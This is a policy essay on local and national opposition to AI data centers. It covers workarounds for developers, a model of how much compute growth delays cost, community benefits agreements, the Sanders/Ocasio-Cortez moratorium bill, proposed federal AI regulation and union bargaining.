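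Even these cases show only that a site was lost. Amazon and QTS's customers can still use their chips in other buildings, but nobody has published a systematic count of how often they do. Bousquin (2026) reports in *Megaprojects in the face of moratoriums* that national spending on data centers was accelerating in the fall of 2026 despite the new restrictions. That suggests companies have found enough other sites so far, but the spending could also reflect approvals from a year or two earlier, in which case the effect of the 2026 refusals would appear later.

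### Ways around a local refusal

Companies that can't get a site or a grid connection in a popular area have several alternatives, all of which require someone's permission.

| Alternative | What it avoids | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines on site | Waiting for the grid | Zoning approval, an air permit, a gas supply |
| Remote private land | Most of the neighbors | Approval from the county in most states, environmental permits, power, a fiber-optic line |
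| Federal land | Local zoning, in general | A lease from a federal agency, usually a federal environmental review, state permits, a utility contract unless it makes its own power |
| Another country | American land and grid approvals | The host country's approvals and, for some countries, an American export license for the chips |

Generating power from gas on site can save a lot of time. xAI, now part of SpaceX, opened its first Memphis data center in 2024 using mobile gas turbines while it waited for more power from the grid. The county health department didn't issue an air permit for 15 of the turbines until July 2025, after months of complaints that xAI was running them illegally.

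But a gas plant can also make the neighbors angrier. In Pittsylvania County, Virginia, the developer Balico proposed a campus with its own 3,500-megawatt gas plant. Three days before the county board voted in April 2025, environmental lawyers released a Harvard study that estimated the plant's cumulative health costs at $625 million. Gutierrez reports that the board voted 5–2 against letting Balico withdraw and then 6–1 against the rezoning, so that the company couldn't simply apply again.

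Muhlenberg Township, Ohio, introduced a 12-month moratorium after residents objected to a campus that would have been entirely off the grid (Uptime Institute, 2026). In Christian County, Illinois, Eagle Rock Partners abandoned a 1,000-megawatt data center because of concerns about the unbuilt gas plant that was supposed to power it (Olsen, 2026, *Data center developer abandons plans for Christian County*).

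Developers have won approval for remote sites in some places but not others. In May 2026, the three commissioners of Box Elder County, Utah, approved the huge Project Stratos while hundreds of opponents protested, according to Reason's *Expect the Data Center Backlash To Get Worse* (2026). One commissioner said people had the right to do what they liked with their property. That August, Pinal County rejected the La Osa project in the Arizona desert 4–1, even though the developer had offered to shrink it by 80%, according to Holland & Hart's *The Land Use Lesson at La Osa Energy Center*.

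Companies that build abroad face government limits there too. Denmark, for example, has paused new grid connections for data centers, according to The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects* (2026). Companies can still choose from many countries, but a site in Johor can't serve a customer whose contracts require its data to stay in the United States.

### How much computing power does a delay cost?

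A simple model gives a rough answer. Suppose total computing power doubles every T months, and a share s of each year's new capacity arrives d months late. The on-time part is then 1 − s of what the total would have been. The late part is as large as it should have been d months earlier, which is s × 2^(−d/T). Subtracting both from 1 gives the shortfall:

s(1 − 2^(−d/T))

Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, which makes the doubling time T about 9 months. If 20% of new capacity arrives a year late, total computing power is about 12% lower than it would have been. At this growth rate, the world reaches any given level of computing power less than two months later than it otherwise would.

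| Share affected | Delay | Shortfall | Growth lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 months | 3% | 0.4 months |
| 20% | 6 months | 7% | 1.0 month |
| 20% | 12 months | 12% | 1.7 months |
| 20% | 24 months | 17% | 2.4 months |
| 20% | Never built | 20% | 2.9 months |
| 50% | 12 months | 30% | 4.7 months |

A two-year delay reduces total computing power almost as much as never building, because the total is more than six times larger by the time the late capacity arrives. During the first year, a project that is a year late and one that will never be built reduce the total equally, since both are missing. The fights of 2026 are too recent for the totals to show whether projects were delayed or cancelled.

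The share affected by local opposition is probably much closer to 5% than to 20%. Opponents blocked or delayed about 5% of known American projects in the first half of 2026, and many data centers are in other countries. If those projects were of average size and arrived a year late, the world would lose less than 12 days of growth in computing power.

The result depends only slightly on the doubling time, T. Epoch's figure is for new chips, while the model uses total capacity, but the two grow at the same rate if growth is steady. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that total capacity grows 2.6 times in a year, doubling in just under 9 months. Epoch AI has also estimated growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022, which is a doubling in about 7 months. With T = 7, delaying 20% of new capacity by a year causes a shortfall of 14% but sets growth back by only 1.5 months.

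The model's other assumptions matter more. It assumes that delaying a building delays computing power, which is wrong if chips are scarcer than buildings. A company would then install the same chips in another data center, and the refusal might hardly reduce total computing power. A delayed building may also open with newer, faster chips than its owner first planned, which makes up some of the loss.

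The model could also understate the loss, because it holds the affected share constant and leaves out any delay that refusals cause other projects. If many towns refuse at once, companies will compete for the remaining powered sites, and even willing towns may have no grid capacity left. Computing power would then grow more slowly, instead of staying a fixed number of months behind. If the doubling time rose from 9 months to 12, computing power would grow 8-fold over three years instead of 16-fold, and the gap would keep widening.

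Refusing a site could also set one company back even if the world's total computing power hardly changes. The computing power of the largest single AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. A company counting on one such campus for its next training run could fall a year behind its competitors if a county refuses the site.

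## Can control over sites be used to govern AI?

Some people who live nowhere near a data center want to slow AI down because they worry that advanced AI could help people build weapons, concentrate power in very few hands or escape human control. A government can find a data center and stop its construction, which is much harder to do with software.

Andy Masley, a blogger who shares these worries, thinks it is lucky for AI governance that the most advanced models need a small number of gigantic campuses. He guesses that companies train them at about a dozen, all large and hot enough to be fairly easy to find. Epoch AI estimates that a very large data center usually takes one to three years to build, though xAI finished its first in Memphis in 122 days and Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana will probably take four or five years. During construction, the company depends on land, power and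 permits that other people control.

A government could use this dependence to delay new computing power, to make the developer pay for permission, or to set rules for the AI that runs in the data center. Local governments have often delayed projects or obtained payments from developers, but they have hardly tried to set rules for AI.

### What have local deals obtained?

In late 2025, Lancaster, Pennsylvania, signed the best-known community benefits agreement for data centers. It lasts 20 years and covers three AI data centers on two campuses, according to Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development*.

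| Subject | What the developers promised | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $20.25 million for a community foundation and a city clean energy fund | A small committee with no direct community representative decides how to spend the foundation's share |
| Water | At most 20,000 gallons of city water a day at each campus | Few, because a meter can show whether they comply |
| Power | Only clean electricity | They can buy credits instead, and a violation costs them at most $10 million |
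| Noise | No campus louder than the existing background level at certain neighboring properties | No decibel limit, and possibly no limit on the two campuses' combined noise |
| Jobs | A local hiring plan with percentage goals | They only have to make "good faith efforts" |

The city can ask a court to enforce these promises, and in serious cases a court might stop the data centers from operating. But a small city may not be able to afford a long lawsuit against a rich company. The money is also modest, at about $350 for each of Lancaster's roughly 58,000 residents. Saline Township's settlement comes to about $6,000 per resident, although much of that goes to fire services that also cover its neighbors.

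The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, found more agreements through news stories and public records requests. Its paper *Before Breaking Ground* compares ten of them, most of which go by other names, such as "development agreement". Eight of the ten mention public improvements. In Cedar Rapids, Iowa, data center operators pay into a community fund every year for each data center, according to the think tank Third Way. A developer promised St. Louis "reasonable efforts" to use at least 50% renewable power within five years, but faces no real penalty for missing the goal.

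Some towns give the developer a tax break in return for these payments and can easily lose money on the exchange. If a tax break saves a company $3 million a year for ten years, and the company puts $20 million into a community fund, the public loses $10 million. Schools may lose the most, because they usually depend on property taxes and have no automatic claim on a fund that the city controls. In Ohio, a school board generally has to consent before a city can waive more than 75% of a project's property taxes, which gives the board a chance to demand payments of its own.

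Developers also make informal gifts, which a town can't always enforce, as Daniel Metzger of Columbia's Sabin Center for Climate Change Law told Spotlight PA (2026). Even a binding agreement covers only one project, while an ordinance applies to every data center in the town. For labor standards, AI Now Institute's *Enshrine Labor Demands into Law* ranks community benefits agreements last among four legal tools, after state laws, permit conditions and conditions on tax breaks. The institute's *Considerations for Community Benefits Agreements* also warns that a few residents can weaken a local campaign by trading away concessions without everyone else's consent. In Lancaster, a community group said it received a version of the agreement only two days before the council voted.

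### Could a town set rules for AI?

No published agreement seems to restrict how a company develops or uses AI. The City of Lancaster's *Lancaster CBA Draft* (2025) lists six goals, covering environmental protection, noise, air emissions, clean energy, water, and fire safety and electronic waste. NJEDA's *General Guidance* for New Jersey towns also focuses on planning, infrastructure and local resources.

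A town that tried to go further would have several legal problems. Its zoning power generally covers only land use and its effects on neighbors. A court would probably treat a rule about testing AI models as business regulation, which is outside most towns' authority.

The law also limits a town's ability to trade a permit for promises about AI. Anti-bribery laws make it hard for officials to accept benefits explicitly in return for a permit, Spotlight PA reported, although they can make binding agreements about harms the project may cause. In a series of rulings since 1987, the Supreme Court has also held that, under the U.S. Constitution, land or money demanded for a permit must be closely connected to the project's effects and roughly proportional to them. A town can charge a developer for a fire engine because the data center might catch fire, but it would have much more trouble showing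 that one building is responsible for a chatbot's effect on jobs across the country.

A city has more freedom when it sells land or electricity itself, but probably not enough to govern AI. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled against Alaska, which had required buyers of state timber to process it in Alaska. Four justices reasoned that a state acting as a seller can't control what the buyer does with the product afterwards.

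Even if the developer agreed voluntarily, it might not be able to keep the promise. In Saline, Related Digital is developing the campus, an Oracle subsidiary is buying the power and OpenAI will use the computers. A contract with Related Digital wouldn't bind OpenAI unless OpenAI signed it. Enforcement would be even harder, because an inspector can measure noise at the fence but can't see which model the chips are training, and the company could do the forbidden work in another data center.

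States have much broader powers than towns, and they can regulate AI companies directly rather than through building permits. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so these laws also carry legal risk.

### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill that would use construction as leverage over AI itself. They wanted to slow AI down "to give democracy a chance to catch up", according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, nobody could build or upgrade an AI data center until Congress had passed laws to ensure that:

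- the federal government reviews AI products for safety and approves them before release
- workers share in the gains from AI, and policies are in place to prevent job losses
- new data centers don't raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies
- affected communities can approve or reject a data center
- the projects create union jobs, with prevailing wages and project labor agreements.

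Congress would also have to end the moratorium explicitly, so it could last for many years.

The bill covers any data center that companies use for AI "at scale", and any above 20 megawatts that has either liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts of power for a single server rack. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge objects that this definition would also cover ordinary cloud facilities, and that AI made up only about a quarter of data centers' work in 2025. Because the bill covers upgrades, it would probably also stop companies from putting newer chips into buildings they already have.

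To keep companies from moving abroad, the bill would ban exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI to countries without comparable laws. Hardly any country has laws on all these subjects, so the ban would initially apply to almost the whole world, including American allies.

Under the bill, the Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on every AI data center and could inspect sites and issue subpoenas. The reports must cover topics such as water, noise, wages and cooling chemicals, but not the number of chips or the models that companies train on them. The omission is strange for a bill about the dangers of AI, because a safety regulator would need that information most.

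More than 200 environmental groups have called for a national moratorium, according to AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, and the largest nurses' union has endorsed the bill. Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors, all Democrats, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

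The November elections gave the bill's supporters more power. On November 17, the advocacy group Food & Water Watch held a press conference for the bill outside the Capitol, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). The speakers included Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee, and two newly elected members. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, also called for a data center moratorium that month, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

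The bill still has little chance of becoming law soon, since its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in January and get it past Trump's likely veto. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a moratorium "risks rationing access to digital services". Matt Hasan, an economist, told Newsweek he doubted that congressional critics of data centers would stay united. He said many of them want companies to pay their own costs, which is very different from being prepared to stop construction nationally.

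### Regulating AI models directly

Purser argues that a government worried about AI should regulate AI. By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to do so. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

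| Proposal | What the government would control | Who would test the models |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium | Construction, upgrades and exports of computing hardware | The federal government, but only after Congress passes another law |
| SAFE AI Act | Models before release or internal use, and possibly the pace of development | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| MONITOR Act | Release of advanced models, which would need approval | Independent organizations |
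| FRONTIER Act | Dangerous models, but with no binding federal safety standards | Independent organizations |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what supporters of a moratorium want. It would let the regulator limit how fast a company's models improve, or limit the "inputs to the development of frontier models", which presumably include computing power. The regulator could then cap the computing power a company uses for training without blocking data centers for hospitals or banks, and the company couldn't avoid the cap by moving to another county.

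A moratorium would take effect the day it became law, while most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start, which Hashim calls "a very, very long wait" given how quickly AI is advancing. But the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. The act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer.

### Would stopping construction make AI safer?

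People who worry about AI risk disagree about data center moratoria, partly because some mean a national halt and others mean the local and state pauses that already exist.

Local pauses barely slow AI. The disputes of early 2026 probably set back growth in the world's computing power by less than 12 days. Masley cites an estimate by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, that a one-year ban in a single state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, even if none of the blocked data centers moved elsewhere.

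A national halt would have a much bigger effect. A one-year halt would set growth in the world's capacity back by 4.7 months if half of the new capacity would have been American, and by nearly eight months if three-quarters would have been.

The most advanced models would probably lose less time than that, because companies could move existing chips from serving customers to training and would keep improving their methods. Masley expects restrictions to make AI slower and more expensive for ordinary users without affecting most of the training he worries about. This is a strong argument against state bans but a weaker one against a national halt, because a company can take only a limited number of chips away from paying customers.

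Some people fear an "overhang", in which progress would jump once the halt ended because companies would install several years' worth of better chips at once. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, the research group AI Impacts looked for this pattern in several hundred graphs of other technologies. The closest example was the land speed record. A full catch-up after a pause therefore seems rare, although probably few of those technologies were improving as fast as AI chips.

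A halt might also give safety advocates bargaining power, because companies that wanted to build again would have a reason to accept regulation. But lobbying for repeal would be easier for those companies, because Congress could repeal the moratorium with one short law, while meeting its conditions would require legislation on AI safety, jobs, energy and subsidies. A Congress with enough votes to stop construction over the industry's objections could probably also pass an AI safety law directly.

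The campaign for a moratorium could still help indirectly, by bringing more people into politics. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) describes local opponents as the kind of broad working-class coalition that the left has long wanted. A reply in the same magazine, *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026), argues that moratoria won't produce democratic control of AI. One reader of Purser's article defended the Sanders bill as a way to introduce people who care about jobs or the environment to the risks of AI.

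Some evidence suggests that opposition to data centers is about more than their effects on the neighborhood. In a June 2026 poll by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI companies, 49% of people supported a moratorium on new data centers but only 34% would oppose one near their home, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). Local officials told the Federation of American Scientists that complaints about particular projects had broadened into blanket opposition over the previous six to twelve months. But Masley points to a Heatmap poll in which opponents gave their reasons in their own words, and very few mentioned anything like the risks AI safety researchers study.

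Members of Congress released the SAFE AI and MONITOR proposals about a month after an election that went very badly for data centers. The backlash against data centers may have encouraged them, but voters' fears about AI itself may have too.

Masley worries that politicians will get credit for being tough on AI by opposing data centers and then lose interest in regulating the models. The conditions politicians have attached to pauses suggest he is right to worry, because a company could meet all of them without changing anything about its AI. Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia wants a statewide moratorium with exceptions for projects that don't raise bills, pollute or depend on secret deals, Newsweek reported. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas paused new grid connections until the state completes an audit, according to Jacobin. New York's pause lasts until the state finishes an environmental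 study.

The U.S. Senate also voted 73–25 on November 9 to advance a large infrastructure bill that would require data centers to pay for the power and grid upgrades they need (Greenwood, 2026, *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills*). The vote was procedural, but it shows that it is much easier to agree on electricity costs than on AI.

Purser expects a moratorium to push data centers into places with weaker rules, citing Singapore's pause as an example. This is a problem for state bans, although a company that moves from New York to Texas remains under federal law. Moving abroad on the scale that a national halt would require is harder. Purser cites a forecast that data center capacity in the Middle East will grow from 1 gigawatt to 3.3 gigawatts in five years. That total is less than the capacity of two and a half campuses the size of Saline's.

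Masley adds that restrictions could push companies to spread their computers across smaller buildings, which would make training harder to monitor. There is little sign of this so far, since the largest AI data centers have kept growing very quickly.

A long national halt would give other countries time to catch up. If American computing power stopped growing, a country with a fifth as much could match it in about 21 months by increasing its own 2.5-fold a year. China might not manage that rate, because it would need enormous numbers of advanced chips and the bill would cut off American exports of them. Purser thinks the cutoff would help in the short run but also encourage other countries to develop their own chips. She would rather use America's control over advanced chips to negotiate about AI safety than to impose American labor and environmental rules on other countries.

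The bill quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as open to slowing down if others did too. It doesn't provide for negotiations with China or anyone else, so it wouldn't by itself meet their condition. Masley opposes state moratoria but thinks a national one with strict export controls might be good policy, so he disagrees with the bill's supporters mainly about whether the local fights will ever lead to a national moratorium.

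### Could construction unions bargain over AI?

Construction unions have more direct influence over data center sites than AI safety groups do, because their members build the data centers. Jacobin has argued that public opposition puts these unions in a good position to make demands about AI safety, job protection and profits. So far the unions have mostly asked for union jobs, wages and training. No published project labor agreement for a data center seems to limit how anyone uses AI.

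American labor law is one reason. It requires employers to bargain with a union over the pay and working conditions of the employees the union represents. An electrician at a data center usually works for a contractor, who has no say in how a hospital uses AI to monitor nurses. The law also generally bars a union from pressuring one company to change how another treats its workers. An exemption lets construction unions restrict subcontracting, but only for work at the construction site.

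Construction unions also have little reason to risk holding out for rules on AI. A local that did so could lose the project to a non-union contractor, and its members would go without work for the sake of people in other unions. Because project labor agreements normally rule out strikes, the local would have to make any demand about AI before signing one.

Voluntary deals leave unions more room to negotiate. The building trades' partnership with OpenAI is not a labor contract, so the unions could have asked for promises about AI in the workplace in return for their help with permits. The announcement did not mention any such promises.

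The AFL-CIO represents both the electricians and the nurses, so it could try to connect the two issues. Its June resolution covered both union-built data centers and AI at work, but apparently didn't make one a condition of the other. Sara Nelson, the flight attendants' leader, told Bloomberg Law that all the unions needed to get "in one room" to discuss how AI affects their industries.

Workers have had more success bargaining over AI with their own employers. In 2023, Hollywood screenwriters went on strike for 148 days and won a contract that stops studios from requiring them to use AI. The studios needed those writers to make films, but a hospital can still buy AI software when electricians at a data center are on strike.
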